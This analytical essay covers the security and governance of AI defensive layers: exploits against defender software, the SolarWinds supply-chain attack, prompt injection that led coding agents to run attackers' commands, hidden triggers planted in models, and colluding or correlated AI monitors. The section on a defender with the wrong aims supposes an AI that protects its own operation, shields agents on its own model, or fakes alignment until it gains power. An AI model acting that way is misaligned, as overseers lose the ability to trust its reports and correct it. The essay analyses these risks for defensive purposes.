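A defender can also limit the damage from a bad update. It could ignore a rule it can't read, or go back to the previous set of rules after two crashes in a row. Security companies could move more of their software out of the kernel, so that an error would be less likely to stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike says it does this as far as Windows allows, but that Windows does not yet support a robust security product with no kernel driver. These measures give up some protection, because a sensor outside the kernel may detect less, and an attacker might learn to cause crashes to bring back older rules.

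### The cost of using one product everywhere

Running one security product on every machine is cheaper than running several. Staff learn one set of controls, a new rule has to work in only one system, and a large vendor's customers benefit from what it learns from attacks elsewhere. But a single fault can then affect every machine. Trying an update on a few machines first limits how far a fault spreads, provided somebody notices it before the update reaches the rest. Running different products on different machines limits the spread even if nobody notices the fault.

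Suppose each vendor has a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that disables all its customers' machines. If a country uses one vendor, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing every machine. If it divides its machines equally between two vendors whose failures are independent, the chance of losing half is about 2 per cent, and the chance of losing all of them falls to 1 in 10,000. The average number of machines lost each year is the same either way. A second vendor therefore makes failures more frequent but makes losing every machine much less likely. That is a good trade-off for hospitals that can send patients to one another, but not for a small firm with ten laptops.

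The calculation depends on the failures being independent, and different brand names don't guarantee that. Two security products may both rely on the same part of Windows, or on an open-source component that neither vendor wrote. PHP runs on so many systems that thousands of organisations may have to patch the same flaw in the same week. Two AI defenders could likewise be built on the same model, so a change to it would alter both.

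Variety can also make faults harder to find. When millions of machines share a configuration, somebody usually runs into a problem early and reports it. Exchange Online's gateways lacked that early warning because their configuration differed from standard Windows, but they were similar enough to each other that most of the affected ones failed together.

An organisation that can't afford two products can get some of the same benefit by updating its systems at different times. A hospital could give its main records system a new rule on Monday and the backup on Tuesday, unless an attack was already under way. Both would run the same product with the same controls, but a rule that crashed the main system within a day would leave the backup working.

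## The defender as a target: compromise, deception and shared weaknesses

The faulty updates from McAfee and CrowdStrike were accidents, but an attacker who took over a defensive layer could do the same damage on purpose. The layer is an unusually attractive target because it reads nearly everything on the machines it guards, including passwords and plans that would help an intruder. It also has high privileges because it must inspect and stop other programs. The machines install its updates automatically, and administrators seldom suspect it. Security Affairs' *Chaotic Eclipse Releases Crowdstrike Falcon ZeroDay FalconFlank* notes that someone with limited access to a machine may try to gain more by abusing its security software.

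An attacker who controlled the layer could shut everything down, but might gain more by leaving the layer running and making it ignore one intruder. The owner would then keep relying on a defence that no longer worked against that intruder.

Attackers can compromise the layer through flaws in its code, the content it reads, or the company that supplies it. The layer could also go wrong without an attacker, if its AI has aims the owner never intended.

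### Flaws in the defender's own code

Microsoft Defender is built into Windows, so a flaw in it can affect a vast number of computers. In 2026 a pseudonymous researcher, Nightmare Eclipse, published a series of exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) for such flaws before Microsoft had fixed them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researcher was responding to how Microsoft had handled the disclosure process.

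By mid-April attackers were using three of these exploits. BlueHammer and RedSun let someone with limited access take full control of a machine, and UnDefend stopped Defender from receiving new detection rules. Microsoft fixed BlueHammer that month, and the US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies until 6 May to install the fix. The security company Vectra pointed out that the exploits worked well together. An intruder could take control of a machine and then leave Defender running with increasingly outdated rules. Anyone who checked only that Defender was switched on would have seen nothing wrong.

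In May, Microsoft released emergency fixes for two Defender flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Patches Two Actively Exploited Defender Zero-Days on Windows*. One gave attackers full control of the device and the other could crash it.

The researcher then found ways around Microsoft's fixes. UT Austin RSOC's *The security tool became the attack* (2026) reports that a new exploit, RoguePlanet, appeared on 9 June, hours after Microsoft's monthly update. Malwarebytes' *Microsoft fixes RoguePlanet zero-day in Defender* (2026) reported the fix on 9 July. The researcher responded with a post about two further problems, as iTnews' *Microsoft fixes 'RoguePlanet' Defender zero-day as researcher finds new holes* reports, and on 11 August released ShieldBreak, which bypassed the fix. SecurityWeek's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender*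 (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed ShieldBreak on 3 September, and that about a week later the researcher published ShieldCrash to show that this fix was also incomplete. Going by these dates, a working exploit for this family of flaws was public and unfixed for about 53 of the 86 days between 9 June and 3 September.

Malwarebytes describes the starting point for these exploits as access to a standard user account, which an intruder can often get remotely with a stolen password. Harper (2026), in *Microsoft Scrambles To Patch ShieldBreak Zero-Day Flaw In Windows Defender*, therefore seems too reassuring in considering them almost entirely a concern for businesses and public networks, on the grounds that they require direct access to the hardware.

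In mid-August, while ShieldBreak was still unfixed, an update made Defender's scans crash a few seconds after starting. Windows Central's *Is Microsoft Defender crashing on your PC?* reports that users suspected that an attempt to limit ShieldBreak had caused the crashes, but Microsoft had not commented. A newer update fixed the problem, and going back to an older one reportedly did too. If the users were right, anyone who went back may have lost some protection against ShieldBreak to get scans working again.

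Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar told SecurityWeek that successive failed fixes suggest Microsoft may need to redesign this part of Defender instead of patching it again. Later findings fit that view but don't prove it. *Researcher Drops BigDiskBuster Zero-Day PoC That Blocks Microsoft Defender Updates* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another, then-unpatched way to leave Defender with old rules. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) describes a November exploit that used Defender and another Windows component to gain full control.

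This doesn't mean people would be safer without Defender. Most of these exploits help an attacker who is already on the machine, and without Defender more attackers would get that far. The reports also omit how many organisations were harmed. But the flaws were in ordinary code, and a layer built around an AI model will contain plenty of that, along with a model that attackers can deceive.

### Hostile content that the defender has to read

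A language model that investigates attacks has to read text that attackers wrote. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

*Friendly Fire*, a brief from the research institute AI Now, describes what this can do to a defender. Researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf had popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check whether someone else's code was safe, a use the companies often advertise. Hostile instructions in the material they were checking led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's own machine, and the agents' existing safeguards did not stop this.

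AI Now argues that nobody can fix the problem within the model, because current models can't tell untrusted data from safe instructions. It advises organisations not to use AI agents for cyber defence or critical infrastructure. It also doubts that human approval is enough, since people under time pressure tire of approval requests and come to trust the machine.

A proof of concept can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether every future model will have the same weakness. AI Now's advice against all such use therefore goes further than its experiment supports. Even so, a defensive layer that is hard to fool could still be compromised, because attackers can keep trying. If the layer resists 99.9 per cent of hostile instructions and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding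 at least once. The attacker could then try the successful text on every other machine that runs the same model. Failed attempts might expose the attacker first, provided the layer records them and somebody checks the records.

The harm from a successful injection depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can only read and report, the attacker can make it report that hostile code is safe. This false negative is dangerous, but the attacker still has to get past any other defences. If the agent can also run commands, a few lines of injected text may be enough for the attacker to take over the machine.

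AI Now's narrower advice reflects this difference. It recommends against letting an agent read untrusted data while it can run any command or reach critical systems, and against using such an agent's output to inform safety-critical decisions. An owner can meet the access conditions by removing permissions. The output condition is much harder for a defensive layer to meet, because its purpose is to inform those decisions.

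### A corrupted supplier

An attacker can also break into the layer's supplier instead of attacking its customers directly. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence got into the company's systems and added hidden code to Orion. From March 2020, SolarWinds sent out updates containing this code, and up to 18,000 organisations installed them. The US government found that the hackers then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

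The updates carried a valid digital signature from SolarWinds. A signature proves who sent an update, but if someone tampers with the update before the sender signs it, the signature only makes the tampered version look trustworthy. A staged rollout would probably not have helped either, because Orion kept working normally and a trial on a few machines would have found no crashes to investigate.

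FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the sabotage in December, about nine months after the first compromised updates. It was investigating a theft of its own tools when it traced the break-in to Orion. The US government then ordered federal agencies to disconnect the program, so they had to investigate a serious intrusion without one of their main monitoring tools.

Only about one in 160 organisations that installed the updates seems to have suffered a further break-in. The hackers presumably chose the targets that interested them most, and they had a limited number of people. AI agents could ease that limit, and a similar attack on the supplier of a defensive layer might then do more damage to far more of its customers.

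An AI layer also depends on whoever trained its model and supplied the training data. Someone who tampered with the training or the data might teach the model to ignore a particular kind of intruder. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove a hidden trigger planted in a model. Inspecting the model might not reveal such a trigger, because nobody can read billions of numerical weights the way a programmer reads code.

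### A defender with the wrong aims

The defending AI might also have aims that nobody planted. It might protect its own operation, or treat agents that run on the same model leniently. It might also act as if it shared its owner's aims until it had enough power to stop pretending, which Dung and Mai call deceptive alignment. The models that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 were not defenders, so those incidents are weak evidence of how likely a defender is to have such aims.

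A misaligned defender would be harder to spot than other rogue agents because it would already have permission for its actions. If it isolated a machine for bad reasons, the record would look much like ordinary work, and if it chose not to raise an alarm, there might be no record.

Good behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if a defender with hidden aims would probably fail that test. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a defender has hidden aims, and that every honest defender passes. A pass lowers that chance only to 0.9 per cent if nine in ten defenders with hidden aims would also pass, but to about 0.1 per cent if one in ten would.

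Researchers can estimate how well an audit detects hidden aims by training models to have one and checking whether auditors who haven't been told about it can find it. If the auditors usually miss these planted aims, a clean audit of the real defender is weak evidence that it has no hidden aim. But planted aims may be easier to find than those that develop during ordinary training, so this method may overstate how well the audit works.

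Testers could also gather evidence by releasing rogue agents during normal operation without telling the defender. If the defender missed 20 of 1,000 agents running on another company's model but 200 of 1,000 running on its own model, that would be a good reason to remove it, although the cause might be a blind spot rather than loyalty. Researchers could also examine the model's internal computations for signs of deception, but Dung and Mai warn that a deceptive model might fool those methods too.

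### When many AIs watch each other

The ALIGN chapter's design relies on AI systems that monitor one another, and the argument for this is reasonable. A lone monitor might have to be more capable than the agents it watches, and people might then lose control of it. In a network, each AI watches from a different angle, so none has to understand an agent completely, and if one monitor goes wrong, the others can catch it. Supporters accept that the network would be imperfect, but claim that deceiving it gets multiplicatively harder as monitors are added, to the extent that they detect deception independently.

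The benefit of using several monitors depends largely on their misses being independent. If each monitor has a chance *p* of missing a threat, and the misses are independent, the chance that all *n* monitors miss it is *p* to the power *n*. Five such monitors that each miss one threat in ten would all miss only one threat in 100,000.

Now let *c* be the chance of a shared-cause failure, in which every monitor misses the threat because all of them have the same weakness. The rest of the time they fail independently. The chance that they all miss the threat is then:

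*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 5 and *c* = 0.01, the result is about 1 per cent, or 1,000 times the figure for independent monitors. Almost all of it comes from *c*, which extra monitors do not reduce.

| Number of monitors | No shared failures | *c* = 0.1 per cent | *c* = 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 1% |

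When *c* is 1 per cent, a fourth monitor adds very little and a thousandth adds nothing measurable. Halving *c* would help more than adding a million monitors.

Shared weaknesses are easy to create by accident, for instance by running every monitor on the same model or giving them all the same logs. The monitors may also learn to collude. Attackers will look for shared weaknesses, so *c* depends on the attacker. It may be 1 per cent against ordinary intruders and close to 100 per cent against someone who has found a text that fools the underlying model.

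The multiplicative claim also assumes that one alarm is enough to make the network act. Under that rule, a single mistaken or hijacked monitor could get a harmless agent isolated. If each of five monitors wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions, independently of the others, the network will wrongly act on about 0.5 per cent. Requiring three of the five to agree nearly eliminates these errors, but the network then misses a threat whenever at least three monitors miss it. Even with no shared failures, that happens about 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with once in 100,000 when one alarm is enough.

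The ALIGN chapter calls for a network that can reach agreement even if some nodes are compromised. Computer scientists have good methods for this, but the usual ones work only while fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty or hostile. These methods protect well against an attacker who has to take over nodes one at a time, but not against a corrupted update that reaches all of them.

### Do different safety methods fail together?

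Dung and Mai ask a similar question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give AI systems good aims. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

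To find out which case is closer to reality, Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three fit easily into the way companies already train models. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, an AI rates them; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They found that these three share almost all their weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learns to fake good aims early in training, and each relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

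Some techniques have fewer of these weaknesses, but some of those cost more or would produce less capable systems, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, with methods that read and alter a model's internal representations. By their analysis, debate can expose a model that fakes good aims, but the debaters could collude, a problem that doesn't affect the internal methods. Both approaches would still share a weakness with most of the others, since good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations for six of the seven techniques.

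Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument, not experiments. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness isn't enough to work out how often they would fail at the same moment, so we can't get a value for *c* from the paper. The paper covers training and deliberately leaves out monitoring, but it is still relevant to mutual monitoring because monitors from different companies may have been trained in much the same way and so have the same blind spots.

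They advise choosing techniques that fail in different ways, even if those techniques fail more often. The same holds for monitors. In the earlier example, five monitors with a shared weakness together miss 1 per cent of threats, and adding a sixth with the same weakness would not change that. Adding a cruder monitor that misses 30 per cent of threats would cut the figure to 0.3 per cent, provided its misses were independent of the others'.

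### Remedies and their limits

Least privilege means giving each part of the layer only the permissions its job requires. An AI that reads hostile material could work in a sealed environment with no passwords, no network connection and no way to run commands outside it. It could return only a threat score, and a separate program could decide how to respond. An attacker who fooled the AI could get hostile code a low score, but couldn't use the AI to take over the machine. This isolation would weaken investigations, because an agent that can't query other systems will miss some evidence. Sensors are harder to restrict because many need kernel access.

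Buying from separate suppliers makes a shared failure less likely, but switching suppliers doesn't remove the danger. SecurityWeek's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the same researcher also published exploits for security products from CrowdStrike, Avast and Kaspersky. The CrowdStrike exploit involved a feature that removes suspicious macros (small programs inside documents) from Office files. CrowdStrike advised customers to turn off a macro-removal setting while it investigated, and said another feature still protected them.

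Putting two products on one machine can make a takeover easier. Suppose each product misses 10 per cent of attacks and has a 5 per cent chance per year of a flaw that gives intruders full control. If these failures are independent, the pair misses only 1 per cent of attacks, because either product can raise the alarm. But the yearly chance of such a flaw rises to nearly 10 per cent, because a flaw in either product is enough. The second product should usually watch from somewhere else, such as the network, where it needs no control over the machine.

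Some limits shouldn't depend on any AI's judgment. A short program can cap how many machines the layer isolates in an hour and reject any order to disconnect a hospital's intensive care unit. People can check a few hundred lines of code far more thoroughly than a model, and prompt injection won't work on a program that doesn't interpret text. The layer must not be able to change this program or edit the log of its own actions. The program can stop a compromised layer from doing too much, but it can't detect when the layer is ignoring an intruder. The owner needs planted threats or a second detector to catch that.

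Outside testers can find flaws the supplier has missed. Nightmare Eclipse found ways round two of Microsoft's fixes, but also helped attackers by publishing working exploits before the fixes were ready. Microsoft says it supports coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it. Researchers have more reason to wait if the company responds quickly and commits to a deadline. The owner of a defensive layer could also pay outsiders to attack each fix before release and, as Seker recommends, to look for related flaws.

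Testers also need to attack all the monitors together, because separate tests can't measure how often they fail at once. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, testers would need to run about 3,000 attacks, and see every one caught by at least one monitor, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 gets past them all. The attacks would have to be as varied and inventive as real ones, since 3,000 versions of the same trick would mostly test the same weakness.

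## Who controls the defender and what stops abuse

A defensive layer can do great harm if its owner wants the wrong thing, even if it keeps every intruder out and its AI does exactly what the owner wants. Choosing a good owner isn't enough, because governments lose elections and companies change hands while the layer and its permissions stay in place.

### Four powers

An owner can decide what counts as a threat, see the data the layer collects, order the layer to act, and grant or refuse its protection. Proposals tend to combine these powers, but each allows a different abuse. An owner can add an opposition party's messaging app to the list of threats, read a competitor's email without disrupting anything, or disconnect a newspaper the day before an election. The owner can also withhold the latest detection rules from a hospital, which may not find out until an attack gets through.

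Different parties can hold these powers. For example, a vendor could write the detection rules, while the hospital that buys them keeps its own logs and decides when to isolate a machine. A contract could require the vendor to send every customer the same rules on the same day. A vendor that wanted to shut the hospital down would then need the hospital's staff to cooperate. But the vendor learns less from attacks if it can't see the logs.

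Control over AI defences includes the power to withhold them, which the US government used in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, even one living in the United States (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Foreign users got Fable back on 1 July. The department was responding to the Fable 5 jailbreak, but it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defence. If so, whoever can withdraw a model can weaken another country's defences. Anthropic held a similar power when it chose who received Claude Mythos Preview.

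Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. That possibility led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Countries may also build their own defensive AI, which would be wasteful but would leave them less dependent on one owner.

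### Bostrom's argument for a central defender

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives the best-known argument for a defender with very great powers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody may one day discover a cheap, easy way to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it, whatever it cost them.
3. Secrecy, controls on materials and the threat of punishment would not stop them all.
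4. Preventive policing could, if states watched everyone closely enough to step in before an attack.
5. A single country that refused to police its people this way could doom the rest, so the world would also need an authority able to compel it.
6. Building all this takes years and the warning might come only days ahead, so the work may have to start before anyone has seen the danger.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it, meaning that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

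He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million of the world's eight billion people is 8,000. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. To expect fewer than one successful attack, the police would have to miss fewer than one in 8,000.

The weaker remedies fail, starting with secrecy, because other scientists would make the same discovery. Nobody could remove all the glass and metal from circulation. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the remaining half could still be more than enough to cause the damage.

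He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. The AI passes suspicious footage to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send the police. Monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. This design is more cautious than the ALIGN chapter's because people decide how to act on what the AI detects, but it covers far more of life.

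A system that picked out plotters to lock up would run into the base-rate problem: plotters are so rare that even a small error rate would catch far more innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would put 800,000 innocent people in prison. Even to stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly pick out no more than about one in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people.

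Bostrom concedes that such policing could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. He adds that people might become blandly conventional if they thought everything they did was on record, and that a world government would create a single point of failure, since a group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

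He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a panic. Designers could also require several independent parties to give permission before the system operates. But he gives no overall verdict, and the strength of his argument depends on how likely a black ball is, which he leaves open. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

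Bostrom argues only for a power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city, but a government might read his argument as justifying more. A tag that can recognise someone building a bomb can also recognise someone printing a leaflet, so something other than the technology would have to limit its use.

### Buterin's argument against the centre

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, cites Bostrom's tag as an example of what to avoid. The "d" in d/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defence more than attack, and to prefer those that don't give a central authority more power.

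His main objection to central defence is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid pandemic, though this is disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military. A central defender run by that government would then ignore the most dangerous agents in the country.

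Buterin would rather give people defences they can inspect and run themselves. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, people own pocket air testers, and personal AI assistants running on their own devices steer them away from risky places. Cryptography lets them share readings without revealing much about themselves, and nobody has the power to order them indoors.

He takes seriously the criticism that superintelligent AI may arrive before these defences are ready. His first answer is legal liability, including for owners whose equipment an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. That would give every owner a reason to secure their machines without anyone watching them.

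If liability weren't enough, Buterin would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military ties, sign an approval every week. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. The signatures would cover every device at once, so nobody could quietly exempt an army. He considers both measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

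So even a committed decentraliser ends up with a central switch. But the switch grants only one of the four powers, ordering action, and can order only one action. The three bodies would see nobody's data and couldn't single anyone out.

### Gaps and permanence

Decentralised defence will leave gaps, and how much they matter depends on whether the threat has to spread. Suppose each infected machine would infect *R* others if none had protection, and a share *v* of machines has it. An outbreak shrinks when:

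*R*(1 − *v*) < 1

If *R* is 5, protecting just over 80 per cent of machines is enough to stop the spread. Buterin's imaginary pandemic ends this way, with about 60 per cent of people taking simple precautions on top of widespread air filtering. Partial protection doesn't prevent an attack that does all its damage in one place, because if 99 per cent of cities could stop Bostrom's easy bomb, attackers would go to the other 1 per cent.

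The gaps are also in predictable places. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on poorly funded organisations that have old computers and can't use AI defences, even though they face better-equipped attackers. Free software won't help them much if they have nobody to run it. Buterin accepts that defences without an obvious business model need public funding, and proposes new ways to provide it.

A central defender could cover those organisations, but it might be impossible to remove. If the chance of someone capturing it were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over a century would be 39 per cent. People can recover from the capture of an ordinary agency by voting, suing, striking or leaking documents. All of these require some ability to organise out of sight, and the owner of Bostrom's Panopticon could watch people organising. A small yearly risk of permanent capture can therefore outweigh a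 larger risk of a recoverable disaster. It doesn't clearly outweigh a likely black ball, so the two sides are partly arguing about how likely a black ball is, which nobody can estimate well.

### How security powers spread and go wrong

Past abuse of human-run surveillance gives some idea of what to expect. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of 12 cases in the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused its systems, several of them to look up partners or former partners. One man looked up six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend on his first day of access. Several cases came to light only because the person confessed, so the true number is probably higher.

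Sometimes the permitted uses widen. In 2008 the council in Poole, an English town, used a law on covert surveillance to follow a family for three weeks because it suspected them of lying about living in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful in 2010. In Singapore, ministers promised that the TraceTogether app would share data only to trace Covid contacts. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also use the data and had done so in a murder case. It then passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes.

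An agency can also stretch the definition of a threat. In the 1960s the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King and sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. After 2001, US law let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the NSA used that law to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised the programme.

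A mistaken order can stand for years if the reasons for it are secret. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport the following January. The government fought her lawsuit for years, partly by arguing that the evidence was secret, and the agent's mistake emerged only around the trial in December 2013.

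Better design can reduce misuse. A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches of a foreign intelligence database, including searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. By then the FBI had changed its software so that staff had to opt in to search this database, which had previously been searched by default. Searches for Americans' information fell from about 3 million in one year to 119,000 in the next. A large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure, so the new default doesn't account for the whole drop.

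We can't tell from these cases how often agencies abuse their powers, because we know only about the abuses that came out. But the cases do show that the cost of staff was one limit on surveillance. The FBI needed agents to listen to King's calls, and it couldn't afford to do the same to everyone. AI would remove that limit, because an AI layer could read everyone's messages and summarise them for its owner at little cost.

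### EternalBlue

A defender can also do harm by keeping a weakness secret. The NSA both spies on foreign computers and helps to protect American ones. It found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network, and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency used the exploit for more than five years and gathered extraordinary intelligence. Telling Microsoft would have led to a patch and ended that intelligence gathering. While the NSA kept the flaw secret, Windows users were exposed to a weakness that their own government, or an ally's, knew about.

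A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit, EternalBlue. After the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit a month later. On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and encrypted victims' files for ransom. The US and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England, and the health service estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments.

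The victims were also partly at fault, because they had 59 days to install the patch, although organisations now typically take 87 days to patch an exploited flaw. The victims would have had years to patch the flaw if the NSA had reported it when it found it.

Keeping a flaw secret carries the risk that somebody else will find or steal it. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of these flaws each year, while researchers linked to Harvard estimated 15 to 20 per cent. Over five years, the RAND rate gives a 25 per cent chance that somebody else finds a given flaw, and a 15 per cent rate gives a 56 per cent chance. These estimates do not include theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

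The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw, and it published the rules in November 2017. Several agencies take part, including those that want to exploit the flaw, but the hospitals it might harm have no say.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found flaws in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so no software patch will remove them. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access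 to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed the discovery, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), published in The Record on 3 December. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it affected algorithms in use. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

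The government also tried to influence the research itself. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did, and that the NSA privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. VandeHei wrote that private talks on the matter had been under way since the summer and likened the result to a secret regulatory regime. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the research.

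The government, largely through the NSA, therefore had a share in all four powers. It assessed the threat, saw findings that others couldn't, asked for action and helped decide who would learn what. As with EternalBlue, a codebreaking agency knows of a secret weakness in systems that everyone uses. This time, though, the public knows that a weakness exists and what to do about it, and the warning took months instead of years.

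There is a good case for withholding the methods, because attackers could use the details at once, while organisations need time to replace their cryptography. Anthropic has published its results when less was at stake. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that affected no system in use. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

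But secrecy makes the findings hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Subtler results, such as a faster attack on AES, may need a computer-checked proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. If the December findings include a practical attack, the companies could show that it works without publishing it, by breaking test keys that outsiders chose. Otherwise, the public has to rely on people with access to the findings. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning whether the NSA is using the weaknesses to spy while everyone else upgrades. Nothing published indicates that it is, but its history with EternalBlue makes the question reasonable.

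Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the case against the pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure of discoveries and closer coordination with security agencies, but not slower research. She argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If legitimate researchers slow down, an adversary may make the discovery first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quote her argument in their statement, have their own reasons to oppose limits on research.

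Even so, their announcement is some evidence for her view. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could as well, although we don't know whether they found the same ones. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese models have come much closer to American ones over the past year. A pause makes more sense if an adversary is more likely to steal the research than to repeat it, because research that nobody has done can't be stolen. But a pause of a few months would cover only a small part of the dangerous period, since Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and most organisations will surely take longer.

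The government asked for the pause in private, much as it had restricted Anthropic's models in June without publishing its criteria. Whether or not the pause was wise, the government could have set an expiry date for it and promised to publish its reasons later, without revealing any mathematics.

### What each check prevents and costs

| Check | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
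| Several keys for grave actions | One person or agency acting alone | Delay, and a missing key holder can block a necessary action |
| Public logs | Hidden or selective action | Attackers can learn from the logs, and targets may lose privacy |
| Courts and appeal | Action without good grounds, and mistakes that last | Time, and judges may hear only the owner's side |
| Expiry dates | Emergency powers that outlast the emergency | Protection may lapse at a bad moment |
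| Independent auditors | Secret misuse and false claims of success | More people with access to sensitive data |
| Defences that users run | Mass surveillance and refusal of protection | Gaps where users lack money or skill |

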